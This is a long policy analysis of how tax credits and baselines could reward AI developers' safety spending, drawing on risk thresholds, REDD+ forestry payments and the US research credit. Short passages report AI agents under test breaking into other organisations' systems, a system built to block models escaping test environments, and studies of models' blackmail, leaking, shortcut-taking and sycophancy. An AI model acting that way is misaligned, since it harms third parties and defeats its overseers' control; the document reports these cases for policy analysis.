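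*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safety from incapability in agents that operate phones by counting safe choices only when the model did something relevant at a risky moment. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored 53.0 and 52.8 percent on ordinary phone tasks, but they chose safely 88.0 and 31.4 percent of the time. Across all eight models, the correlation between capability and safe choices was only 0.239. Eight models are far too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but the gap in safe choices between two models of nearly equal capability is large enough to be interesting.

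A fairer baseline would be the score that one would expect from a model of the same capability. If T is the new model's safety score, K is its capability and T̂(K) is the usual safety score at that capability, the reward would depend on

T − T̂(K).

Suppose a developer's last model scored 50 on capability and 60 on safety, and that in comparable models each extra point of capability goes with 0.8 extra points of safety. The new model scores 65 on capability and 70 on safety. Its safety score is 10 points higher than the old model's, but 2 points below the 72 that its 15-point gain in capability would predict. If each extra point of capability instead went with 0.8 fewer points of safety, the expected safety score would be 48, and the developer would deserve a reward for a new model that scored 55, even though the old one scored higher.

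That link is hard to estimate. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation was only −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. They describe their work as exploratory, and a developer with money at stake would argue about which models belong in the comparison. A larger model can also do better on one measure of safety and worse on another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a preprint on one model family in which shortcut-taking fell from 27.5 to 4.7 percent in a larger version, while sycophancy rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent.

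Comparing models at equal capability is a good way to reward effort, but it leaves out part of the risk. If a model still refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests but can now give expert help with the hundredth, the public may be worse off. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a score that treats capability as a source of risk:

T^(1 − w) × (100 − K)^w.

Here w is the weight on capability, and a higher result is better. If both scores run from 0 to 100 and w is one half, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets about 63. If the next model has a capability score of 60, it needs a safety score of 100 to get the same result. A government would have to decide whether to pay for better safety work or for lower risk, because the same model could earn a reward for one and not the other.

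### Risk compared with what

AI companies already compare risk with a baseline, though they do it to choose safeguards, not to claim money. They often look at marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the risk that would exist without it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two possible baselines for this comparison. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

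*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. It estimates the risk of an event such as a cyberattack from historical frequencies and past incidents, then estimates how much language models add. This does not work in the same way for loss of control over an AI system, which could not happen without AI. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, instead recommends comparing a new model with existing tools and other companies' models. A model that only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get adds very little risk.

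That reasoning is sound for a single release but fails for a series of them. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack was 2.0 percent before AI, each release adds 0.4 percentage points, and no release may add more than 0.5.

| Invented figures | Total risk after release | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second release | 2.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
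| Third release | 3.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Fourth release | 3.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Fifth release | 4.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Only the first of the five releases passes against the pre-AI baseline. All five pass against the post-AI baseline, while total risk doubles. If a government used the post-AI baseline and paid developers for staying under the limit, it would pay for all five.

A relative limit would be worse. If each release could add 20 percent to the existing risk, five releases could raise it from 2.0 to almost 5.0 percent, and the permitted increase would grow each time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth when existing models are the baseline.

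Some companies have made their safeguards depend on their rivals. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) read the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations as they stood in October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors, some only by implication.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause with tighter conditions. OpenAI had to confirm what the rival had done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay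 more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind removed one such clause in September 2025 but kept another that let it adjust security levels when similar public models had weaker security.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a strict safeguard on one company's model costs money and may prevent very little if a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. The company must also judge its rival's model and safeguards correctly from the outside, even though it has an interest in finding them weak.

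The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival has 10 million users, and its weak safeguards lead to one serious incident for every million of them. A developer with 50 million users and almost no incidents then adopts the same safeguards. Total incidents rise from about 10 to 60, even though the developer's model is no worse than the rival's.

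*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 percent chance every month of starting a pandemic. If nine other laboratories are equally careless, the total monthly risk from all ten is about 9.6 percent, of which this one adds 0.9 points. That is almost as much as it would add alone, so the existence of the others is hardly an excuse. When the risks are larger, the presence of other developers reduces the added risk much more. A discussion under the post considers three developers that each carry an independent 80 percent risk. Two of them together bring the total to 96 percent and the third raises it to 99.2, so by this measure an extremely dangerous developer adds only 3.2 points, compared with the 80 it would add alone.

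A reward with a competitor baseline would have the same defect. If a developer's risk doubled from 1 to 2 percent while its rival's rose from 1 to 3 percent, the developer would start to earn money for being safer than its rival. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the related worry that counting the models competitors are expected to release might lead each company to behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

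A government could prevent this drift by fixing the baseline at a date such as the end of 2023. That would be fairly easy to defend early on. But by 2030, someone would have to estimate how much cybercrime there would have been without seven years of AI progress, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue for a high estimate.

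## Whether own-history baselines favour developers with poor records

Under a 25 percent incremental credit with an own-history baseline, Developer A earns $2.5m and Developer B earns $12.5m, even though A spends $110m on safety this year and B spends $60m. After the credit, safety work costs A $107.5m and B $47.5m. The credit therefore widens the gap between their safety costs from $50m to $60m.

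A and B have the same incentive at the margin, since each would earn 25 cents on its next dollar of safety spending, but their total credits differ by $10m. That gap is less than 1 percent of what either company spends on research, so it probably wouldn't decide which of them wins the market. However, A could reasonably question why the credit covers about 21 percent of B's safety spending and only 2 percent of its own.

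### What a poor record is worth

Most of B's advantage comes from its lower baseline. A hypothetical third company, Developer C, spends $60m this year on the same projects as B but spent $55m last year. C earns $1.25m. B earns ten times as much for the same work, only because it spent less the year before.

A developer with a poor record may also find its first improvements cheap. If it has never limited which employees can copy its models, it can start doing so for very little, while a company that did this years ago may need to redesign its data centres to improve security further. Low costs don't raise the credit when the baseline measures spending, because a $1m fix earns $250,000 however much risk it removes. They matter much more when the baseline measures results. If the government paid $1m for each percentage point of improvement on a safety test, and a point cost B $200,000 and A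 $3m, B would make a large profit and A would ignore the reward.

Finally, a poor performer has more room to improve. A developer whose model refuses 70 percent of harmful requests can gain 30 percentage points, while one at 98 percent can gain only 2. Spending has no such limit, although a developer can run out of useful projects. Some of a poor performer's gain may also be luck. A model that did unusually badly on last year's tests will tend to do better this year even if nobody works on it, and an own-history baseline would reward that recovery.

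### The penalty for starting early

Suppose that A also used to spend $10m a year and gradually raised this to $100m before the credit existed. If the baseline moves up every year, A would have earned 25 percent of the $90m increase, or $22.5m in total, by waiting and making the same increase after the credit began. If the government instead froze each developer's baseline at its level just before the credit began, A would receive $22.5m less every year than an otherwise identical developer that had waited.

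Countries met the same problem when discussing payments for protecting tropical forests. The preferred plan was to compare each country's deforestation with its own average over several past years. Ebeling and Yasué (2008), in *Generating carbon finance through avoided deforestation*, pointed out that this would favour countries that had cleared a lot of forest, such as Brazil and Ecuador. Guyana and Suriname, which had kept most of their forest, would gain very little, and so would Costa Rica, which had already brought its deforestation under control. Ebeling and Yasué worried that countries with good records would stop supporting the scheme.

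Own-history baselines would also have given good performers less reason to stay good. *No Forest Left Behind* (da Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2007) looked at tropical countries with forest on more than half of their land and deforestation below the global average of 0.22 percent a year. These countries held 18 percent of tropical forest carbon but had almost no reductions to sell. Loggers and farmers who had to stop clearing land elsewhere might have moved there. The paper proposed measuring these countries against a share of the global average instead, which would have paid them between $365 million and $1.8 billion a year at $10 per ton of carbon dioxide, depending on the share. Remedies like this carry their own risk. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* (Dezécache, Salles and Hérault, 2018) warned that such countries might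 forecast implausibly high deforestation to collect large payments for doing nothing.

The comparison with AI holds best for the incentive to keep going, because an incremental credit pays almost nothing to a developer that cancels a planned cut, as in the Matrix example. The comparison is weaker for displacement, because safety work at one company doesn't cause another to drop its own as directly as protecting forest in one country can send loggers across the border.

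A country's past deforestation was also a poor guide to its future deforestation. Some countries' deforestation was already falling as their economies changed, and Ebeling and Yasué noted that under a historical baseline these countries would earn payments for reductions that would have happened anyway. In other countries deforestation was low but likely to rise, and a historical baseline would give them too little reason to prevent the increase.

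Both mistakes could occur at once under a safety credit. Suppose again that A would have spent $90m without the credit, and that B would have reached $60m anyway. The credit then caused $20m of safety work at A and none at B, yet B received five times as much money as A.

### Paying where the change is largest

The usual reply is that a reward meant to buy change should go where the change is largest. A has already spent last year's $100m, and no payment now can affect that spending. B earned five times as much as A because it added five times as much. If people think A deserves recognition for its earlier work, the government can give it a separate prize and leave the credit as it is.

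For this to justify the larger payment to B, B's extra spending has to do enough good. Suppose that each further dollar on safety achieves less than the one before, so that the benefit of a developer's increase is

k × ln(S / L),

where S is this year's spending, L is last year's, and k measures how much harm that developer's models could do. B's sixfold increase is worth 1.79 × k and A's 10 percent increase is worth 0.095 × k. If the two companies' models are equally dangerous, B's increase does about 19 times as much good as A's, and the government has a bargain.

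Now suppose that A's models are 20 times as dangerous, because they are more capable and have many more users. A's $10m increase is then worth slightly more than B's $50m, but A gets a fifth of the money. An own-history baseline doesn't account for this, because nothing in the formula depends on what a developer's models can do.

The assumption that early dollars do the most good may be wrong. If a monitoring system needs $80m of work before it catches anything, B's first $60m achieves nothing until it spends another $20m. B's researchers may also be less experienced. Still, a company that has done very little probably has some cheap and valuable things left to do.

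The reply also assumes that B's low spending last year was not a response to the expected reward. If B postponed hiring because it knew the credit was coming, part of its $50m increase is only spending delayed from last year.

### When a fixed target pays the leaders instead

Dropping the own-history baseline can produce the opposite failure. In 2005, Rosenthal and colleagues published a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of bonuses that PacifiCare, a large American health insurer, paid to groups of doctors. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature*, about 172 medical groups in California could earn bonuses by meeting fixed quality targets. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the Californian groups with 33 groups in Oregon and Washington that had no bonuses, using three of the measures (screening for cervical and breast cancer, and blood sugar tests for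 people with diabetes).

They then divided the Californian groups by how they had performed at the start.

| Starting position of the medical group | Share of bonus money | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the target | 75% | Smallest |
| Within 10% below the target | About 20% | Between the other two |
| More than 10% below the target | 5% | Largest |

The best groups seem to have understood that they only needed to carry on as before. Under a similar bonus for spending at least $80m on safety, A would receive it and B would get nothing, although B increased its spending by five times as much.

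We can't conclude that the bonuses caused the large improvement among the worst groups. These groups had the most room to improve, and some may have had a bad year before the scheme began. They also had little chance of a bonus in the short term. Rosenthal and colleagues suggested that these groups may have taken the scheme as a sign that pressure to improve would grow.

The overall effect was small too. Only cervical cancer screening improved significantly more in California than in the comparison groups, by 5.3 points against 1.7. *Can You Get What You Pay For?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2009) later separated the effects of PacifiCare's scheme from those of a larger one that several insurers started soon afterwards, whose potential bonuses were around ten times as big. The paper attributed the gain in cervical screening to the larger scheme and found no significant effect of PacifiCare's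 bonuses on any of the three measures.

Mullen and colleagues also explain why a fixed target motivates some groups much more than others. A group far below the target will probably miss it even if it improves a little, and a group far above it will probably meet it even if it slips. PacifiCare set its target for childhood immunisation at 45 percent when the best group in the data had reached only about 15 percent, so the expected bonus was practically zero for everyone.

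The Commonwealth Fund's summary suggests that paying explicitly for improvement would move money towards the weaker groups and might increase the total effect. It also includes the objection that this would condone poor performance and might penalise high achievers. A makes the same objection to the own-history credit. Rosenthal and colleagues thought that a carefully designed scheme could reward both performance and improvement.

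Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, tried something close to this. It began its main experiment with hospital bonuses in 2003, and in late 2006 it changed the rules to encourage more improvement, particularly at the weakest hospitals. Ryan, Blustein and Casalino, in *Medicare’s Flagship Test Of Pay-For-Performance Did Not Spur More Rapid Quality Improvement*, found no evidence that the change worked. In practice, the new rules gave the strongest incentives to hospitals just above the middle of the ranking, so this was a poor test of paying the weakest to improve. But the hospitals with the strongest incentives didn't improve more than the others either, which suggests that hospitals may not respond much to the details of a bonus formula.

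A separate study, reported by the Harvard Gazette (2012), compared death rates among more than 6 million patients in hospitals inside and outside the experiment. Hospitals that initially performed poorly improved about as much outside the experiment as inside it. An own-history baseline would have rewarded participating hospitals for all of their improvement, even though similar hospitals achieved it without bonuses.

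The hospital evidence shows why the government shouldn't treat a large improvement from a poor performer as proof that a financial reward caused it. This doesn't mean B would ignore a credit, because a developer can decide to raise its safety budget, whereas hospital death rates are much harder to change.

### Helping the less careful competitor

So far the two developers' choices have been separate. In a race, money given to one developer also changes what the other does, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled this in their 2023 paper on the price of computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between making its system perform well and making it safe. With different letters for the constants, to avoid confusion with Developers A and B, the model is

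performance: p = b × X_p^β

safety: s = a × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power the developer uses for performance and safety. The constants a and b measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with more computing power. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. When θ is zero, performance makes no difference to safety.

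In a model by Jensen and his co-authors, a developer's chance of winning the race is its performance divided by all developers' total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s / (1 + s). The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer takes a loss if there is one. Jensen and his co-authors computed the choices at which no developer could do better by changing its own plan. They then let one developer buy computing power at half price and compared the overall chance of avoiding disaster.

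The effect of giving cheap computing power to the more careful developer depends on what "careful" means. Suppose it means that the developer expects to lose more from a disaster. Helping it makes its less careful rival fall behind and cut safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to add enough safety to make up for this. If the less careful developer gets the computing power instead, it is under less pressure and can invest more in safety, while the careful one cuts less safety to keep up than its rival would have.

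For this reason, helping the less careful developer reduced risk more when either developer could cause a disaster and θ was low. At higher values of θ, which developer it was better to help depended on the other parameters. In one example, where the careful developer thought a disaster would cost twice as much, helping the less careful developer was better at every value of θ. In another, where safety work was ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the careful developer was better once θ was high enough.

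The answer changes if the careful developer is instead the one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer is better when its rival believes safety is trivially easy. When their beliefs differ less, helping the overconfident rival is sometimes better.

B may have spent little last year because it thinks a disaster wouldn't hurt it much, or because it thinks its models are already safe. The tax authority sees only the spending, so it can't tell which explanation is right, and the two can justify opposite policies.

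The model gives own-history baselines only limited support. Jensen and his co-authors checked their results at many combinations of parameters but did not prove them. Also, unlike a safety credit, the model's subsidy is not tied to safety work. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen judges that conditional subsidies, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better than changing prices alone. The model still gives some reason to think that helping the company with the worse record isn't necessarily a mistake, even if it seems unfair.

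### Repairs after the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems, and both then spent more on security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after its agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. It restarted a large training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

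According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. OpenAI had previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI doesn't give the cost in dollars, so take an invented company that spends $500m a year on running models in work of this kind. Monitoring all of it costs $100m. If the company monitored only half of it last year, its spending on monitoring rises by $50m and an own-history credit pays it $12.5m. A rival of the same size that already monitored everything gets nothing. (A credit limited to research, like ARI's, might cover building the monitor but not running it every day.)

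Most of that $12.5m would probably be a windfall. A company that can't safely restart its most important training run until it has fixed its security already has a strong reason to fix it. OpenAI also said it made the changes because of evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Some of the extra spending would therefore have gone towards keeping up with a more dangerous model, and last year's budget is a poor estimate of what OpenAI would have spent on that without a reward.

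Anthropic's case is more mixed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several things the company did after the incidents, including building a system that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment. But most of its security work began in April, before it knew about any of the incidents. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to repair them. If each engineer cost $200,000 (another invented figure) during the reassignment, the move would have added $30m to spending and up to $7.5m to an own-history credit.

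Anthropic acknowledges that this earlier work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. An annual credit would pay the same rate for the work Anthropic started on its own initiative in April and for its later work to close a gap that had already caused harm.

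A government could refuse to pay for repairs after an incident. That would remove the most obvious windfall, but a developer would then earn more by fixing the problem without telling anyone. The government would also have to decide which spending counted as repair, and in Anthropic's case some of the later work extended projects already under way.

### When the answer is yes

A poor record brings in more money only while a developer is catching up. As long as both companies are above their baselines, B earns more than A when

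S_B − L_B > S_A − L_A,

that is, when B adds more dollars of safety spending than A does. If both increase their safety spending by 50 percent, A earns $12.5m and B earns only $1.25m, so the company with the better record comes out far ahead. If B stays at $10m it earns nothing. A share baseline would remove A's advantage in the first case if both companies' total research spending also grew by half.

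This extra money for B is hardest to defend if A was under pressure to cut back while B was going to catch up anyway or had kept its spending low until the credit arrived. It is a reasonable use of public money if B would otherwise have kept spending about $10m and its models are dangerous enough that the extra work prevents more harm than the same money would at A.

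## How a baseline that follows past spending changes later choices

Developer B earned $12.5m by raising its safety spending from $10m to $60m in one year. If the baseline is always the previous year's spending, B's baseline then rises to $60m, and B earns nothing the next year if it spends $60m again. A company that anticipates this will value the credit at less than 25 cents per extra dollar spent. The effective credit rate is what one extra dollar of safety spending earns, minus the credit it costs the company in later years.

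### The effective credit rate

Take a credit at rate c on spending above the average of the previous three years. An extra dollar this year earns c straight away. It also raises the average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, so the company loses c/3 in each of them. Money lost later matters less than money gained now. If r is the yearly interest rate, a dollar next year is worth d = 1/(1 + r) today, and the effective rate is

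c × [1 − (d + d² + d³)/3].

At an interest rate of 10 percent, d is about 0.909 and the part in square brackets comes to 0.171. A 25 percent credit is then worth about 4.3 percent. If the baseline is last year's spending alone, the company loses the whole of c after one year, and the effective rate is

c × (1 − d),

or about 2.3 percent.

In both cases the company eventually gives back all 25 cents that the extra dollar earned. It keeps only the interest, as if the government had made it an interest-free loan. The three-year average gives a better rate because the company repays the loan more slowly.

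| Interest rate | Effective rate of a 25% credit, baseline is last year | Effective rate of a 25% credit, baseline is three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

The same thing happens if a developer raises its spending permanently. Suppose it hires a safety team that costs $4m a year. With a three-year average as the baseline, the developer earns a reward of $1m in the first year, about $667,000 in the second, about $333,000 in the third and nothing after that, although it still pays the team.

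The government can't easily fix this by offering a higher rate. To give a true incentive of 25 percent, it would need an official rate of about 146 percent if the baseline is the three-year average, or 275 percent if it is last year's spending. A company could then spend $1m once, collect more than $1m, and never claim again.

The formula assumes that the credit continues and that the company stays above its baseline. If the law expires after ten years, as ARI recommends for its own credit, spending in the final year doesn't reduce any later credits. With a three-year average, the effective rate of a 25 percent credit would stay at 4.3 percent through year seven, then rise to 10.5, 17.4 and 25 percent in the last three years. Companies might not expect the credit to expire, since Congress extended the American research credit 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, according to the U.S.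 Treasury's *Research and Experimentation (R&E) Credit*.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this weakening of incentives the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled it for factory managers in a planned economy. A manager earns a bonus of b for each unit of output above a target, and the planner raises the next target by a fraction λ of any excess. The manager has a reason to hold output back, because a good year makes every later year harder. The effective bonus is

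b / (1 + λ/r).

When λ is 1, the target is last year's output, and a 25 percent bonus at 10 percent interest is again worth 2.3 percent. When λ is 0.2, the same bonus is worth 8.3 percent. The bonus is worth the full 25 percent only if the planner ignores past performance when setting targets.

Weitzman's manager loses money when output falls short of the target, whereas a safety tax credit stops at zero. A developer can therefore let its spending drop without penalty and start again from a lower baseline. This makes the incentives more erratic than in Weitzman's model and makes some forms of manipulation profitable.

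### When an extra dollar loses money

The original American research credit also required the baseline to be at least half of current spending. This rule limited how much very fast-growing companies received, and it meant that some of them lost money on each extra dollar they spent on research.

A company that spent $20m on research in each of the last three years and spends $50m this year has a three-year average of $20m, but the half rule lifts its baseline to $25m. Another $1m of spending raises the baseline by $500,000, so at 25 percent the company earns only $125,000. If it then spends $45m, $45m and $50m, it stays above its three-year average without triggering the half rule again, and the extra $1m costs it about $83,000 of credit in each of those years. In today's money, it loses about $207,000 to gain $125,000, an effective rate of −8.2 percent on the extra $1m.

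Other spending patterns give very different rates. In the table below, "above average" means that the company spends more than its three-year average, but not enough for the half rule to apply.

| This year | Next three years | Effective rate of a 25% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | Above average | 4.3% |
| Half rule applies | Above average | −8.2% |
| Below the baseline | Above average | −20.7% |
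| Half rule applies | Half rule applies | 12.5% |
| Above average | Below the baseline | 25.0% |

The third row is probably the most worrying for safety. A developer that expects to recover from a lean year loses almost 21 cents for every dollar it adds to safety spending now, so the credit encourages it to cut deeper. The last row is nearly as strange, because the full incentive goes to a company that plans to cut its spending later.

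A developer can't know its effective rate in advance, because the rate depends on budgets it hasn't set yet. If Developer B had spent $10m in each of the last three years, then raised its spending to $60m and kept it there, its effective rate in the first year would be about 5.6 percent. If it raised its spending to $60m and then let it fall slightly, the rate could be −8.2 percent.

### The American research credit as a test

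Congress adopted this design in 1981, with a 25 percent rate, a three-year average and the half rule. Altshuler's *A Dynamic Analysis of the Research and Experimentation Credit* (1988) found that effective rates from 1981 to 1984 averaged less than a tenth of the official rate, or under 2.5 percent. Eisner, Albert and Sullivan's *The New Incremental Tax Credit for R&D* (1984) concluded that the credit had done little to increase research. Rao's *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (2016) reports both findings. The 1984 study could cover only the credit's first years, when companies had had little time to adjust, but the effect of such a small incentive would have been hard to detect in any case.

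Rao found in confidential tax returns that 45.6 percent of the companies in one sample had negative effective credit rates in 1981. She suggests that many couldn't expand their research quickly enough to earn a credit in its first year, although their spending still raised their later baselines. In her main sample, only 3.4 percent of companies had a negative rate. An earlier estimate by Hall put the share at 17 to 30 percent while the moving average was in force. These figures are too far apart to show how common negative rates normally were. But an AI safety credit could easily have the same problem in its first year, because hiring safety researchers takes time.

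Rao's figures also show why public accounts are a weak basis for judging a credit. Published research spending implied that only 11.8 percent of the same companies had negative rates in 1981. Accounts include research that doesn't qualify for the credit, so using them gave the wrong answer about which companies were above the baseline.

In 1989 Congress changed the formula so that a company's current research spending had much less effect on its later baselines. The new formula took the company's research spending as a share of its revenue from 1984 to 1988, capped that share at 16 percent, and multiplied it by the company's average revenue over the previous four years. A company with a share of 5 percent and average revenue of $2 billion had a baseline of $100 million. If it spent $120 million on research instead of $110 million, the extra $10 million didn't raise the next year's baseline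 unless it brought in more revenue. The half rule remained, and the credit rate was by then 20 percent. New companies received a standard share of 3 percent.

In *An Analysis of the Availability and Incentive Effects*, Gupta, Hwang and Schmidt (2006) studied the effects of this change using data on 1,877 companies from 1981 to 1994. The share of yearly observations in which a company's spending exceeded its baseline fell from 76 to 67 percent. But among companies that exceeded their baseline and owed enough tax to use the credit, research as a share of sales rose between 1986–1989 and 1990–1994, by about 11.6 percent for high-tech companies and 6.3 percent for others. It rose by about 2.4 percent for companies that couldn't use the credit. The researchers estimated that the credit produced about $2.10 of extra research for every dollar of lost tax revenue.

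This is reasonable evidence that the moving average had been holding research back, but the comparison has weaknesses. Companies qualified partly by spending a lot on research compared with their baselines, so those whose research was already growing were more likely to qualify. Gupta and colleagues also had to estimate qualifying research from public accounts, assuming it was half of what companies reported. Rao's tax data also show that fewer companies earned the credit after the reform, but the average after-tax cost of research rose modestly. The reform apparently strengthened the incentive for companies above their baselines and left more companies with no incentive. The effect of the baseline is harder to isolate because another change that year reduced the tax deduction for companies claiming the credit.

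### How much the effective rate matters

A low effective rate does harm mainly if companies respond to tax credits, and Rao's estimates suggest that they do. In her data, a 10 percent fall in the after-tax cost of research raised the average company's research, relative to sales, by 19.8 percent. By contrast, Paul O'Neill, a former US Treasury secretary, thought that anyone who claimed to do more research because of the credit was a fool.

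If safety spending responded as strongly, a developer that would have spent $100m would add about $8.5m at an effective rate of 4.3 percent and about $50m at 25 percent. These figures are rough at best, because they apply Rao's estimate to a much larger subsidy and a much narrower kind of research. A few AI companies might also respond quite differently from thousands of manufacturers.

Some of the response is probably companies relabelling existing work as research. Rao found that companies reacted mainly by increasing the research that qualified for the credit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effectiveness of Research and Experimentation Tax Credits* (1995) reported that a dollar off the cost of research seemed to produce about a dollar of research when it came through the credit, but only 30 to 50 cents when it came from other changes in cost. It suggested that companies might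 have been moving existing work into the tax definition of research, although differences in data and method could also explain the gap. It concluded that nobody could estimate how much research companies would have done without the credit, even after 14 years of experience with it.

### What happened to the fixed baseline

A fixed baseline restores the incentive but becomes less accurate every year. By 2009, some companies' baselines depended on what they had spent 25 years earlier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in *The Research Tax Credit's Design and Administration Can Be Improved* (2009).

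| Companies claiming in 2005 | Highest rate on an extra dollar | Average credit as a share of qualifying research |
|---|---|---|
| Spending below the baseline | 0% | 0% |
| Regular credit, half rule does not apply | 13.0% | 4.1% |
| Regular credit, half rule applies | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The highest rate is 13 percent, not 20, because a company that claims the credit gives up some of its tax deduction for research. Companies subject to the half rule made up about 71 percent of all claimants. They had half the incentive of companies in the row above, but received a larger total credit for each dollar of research.

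GAO concluded that more than half of the credit those companies earned was windfall, without knowing exactly what any of them would otherwise have done. The half rule gave them a credit on half of their research, but even under the most optimistic assumptions, less than 15 percent of their research happened because of the credit. The method would also work for a safety credit if someone could estimate how strongly developers respond to cost.

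The old baselines were also hard to verify because many companies no longer had good records from the 1980s, and base-year spending became a leading source of disputes with the IRS. A developer asked in 2035 to prove what it spent on alignment in 2025 would have even more difficulty, because the meaning of "alignment research" may have changed by then.

A fixed baseline would also go out of date much faster in AI. If a developer's research budget grows by 50 percent a year and safety's share stays constant, its safety spending will be about 7.6 times as high after five years. A dollar baseline set at the start would then equal only 13 percent of current safety spending. The developer would earn the credit on the other 87 percent without having raised safety's share of its budget.

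### The return of the moving average

Congress brought back the moving average in 2006 as an alternative that companies could choose. This credit now pays 14 percent of research spending above half of the average for the previous three years. An extra dollar raises each of the next three baselines by a sixth of a dollar instead of a third. The effective rate of a credit with this baseline is

c × [1 − (d + d² + d³)/6].

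For a 25 percent safety credit at 10 percent interest, setting the baseline at half the average of past spending gives an effective rate of about 14.6 percent, more than three times the rate with the full average. But a developer that spends $100m every year would then receive a windfall of $12.5m a year without increasing its spending, compared with zero if its baseline were the full average.

GAO tested how the alternative would have affected a group of large companies that accounted for about half of all credits. If it had been available in 2003 and 2004, their average incentive would have fallen from 7.4–8.3 percent to 5.6–6.3 percent, and the cost to the government would have risen by about 17 to 29 percent. Companies would have picked whichever formula paid them more in total, and for many this was the one with the weaker incentive. GAO also tried baselines of 75 and 100 percent of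 the average, but these left many more companies with negative rates. It recommended abolishing the older formula and adding a half rule to the new one.

The Treasury's 2016 analysis found that companies using the alternative did 69 percent of the research reported for the credit. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an extra dollar of research earned them 5.0 cents, and their average credit was 5.2 percent of all qualifying research, so a flat credit of about 5 percent would have had nearly the same effect. Another 28 percent of research came from companies whose baseline was always half of current spending, which made their credit exactly flat. Only the remaining 3 percent came from companies with a truly incremental credit.

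The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (February 2026) reaches the same conclusion with newer data. It estimates that the half rule applies to 98 percent of companies using the older formula, which turns their 20 percent credit into a 10 percent one. The alternative formula's 14 percent credit is worth about 8 percent after accounting for its effect on later baselines. The average across both formulas is 8.2 percent, which is higher than the Treasury's figures partly because it leaves out the lost deduction. The Service judges that the credit targets new research no better than a flat credit would, and that a flat credit of around 8.2 percent would cost about the same.

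After more than four decades, the United States has a complicated credit that behaves like a simple one. An incremental safety credit might not end the same way, since Congress could leave out the half rule. But the problem with the moving average follows from arithmetic, and it would affect any developer that plans more than a year ahead.

### Delaying, alternating and moving the work

So far the company has only adjusted how much it spends. It can also change when it spends, or which company does the spending, to get a better baseline.

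The simplest way for a developer to increase its credit is to delay spending. With last year's spending as the baseline, Developer C earned $1.25m for going from $55m to $60m. If it had anticipated the credit and postponed $10m of testing from the first year to the second, it would have spent $45m and then $70m, and earned $6.25m. Its next baseline would be $10m higher, which would reduce its next credit by $2.5m if its spending kept growing, but it would still gain $2.5m overall. The public would get the postponed testing a year late, possibly after C had released the model.

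Developers have a much stronger incentive to cut safety spending if the government announces that it will freeze the baseline at a year that isn't over yet. With a 25 percent credit lasting ten years, every dollar a developer cuts from its base-year spending earns it 25 cents in each later year that it spends above its baseline. Over all ten years, at 10 percent interest, this adds up to about $1.54 in today's money, which is more than the dollar it cut. The 1989 reform avoided this problem by using years that had already ended.

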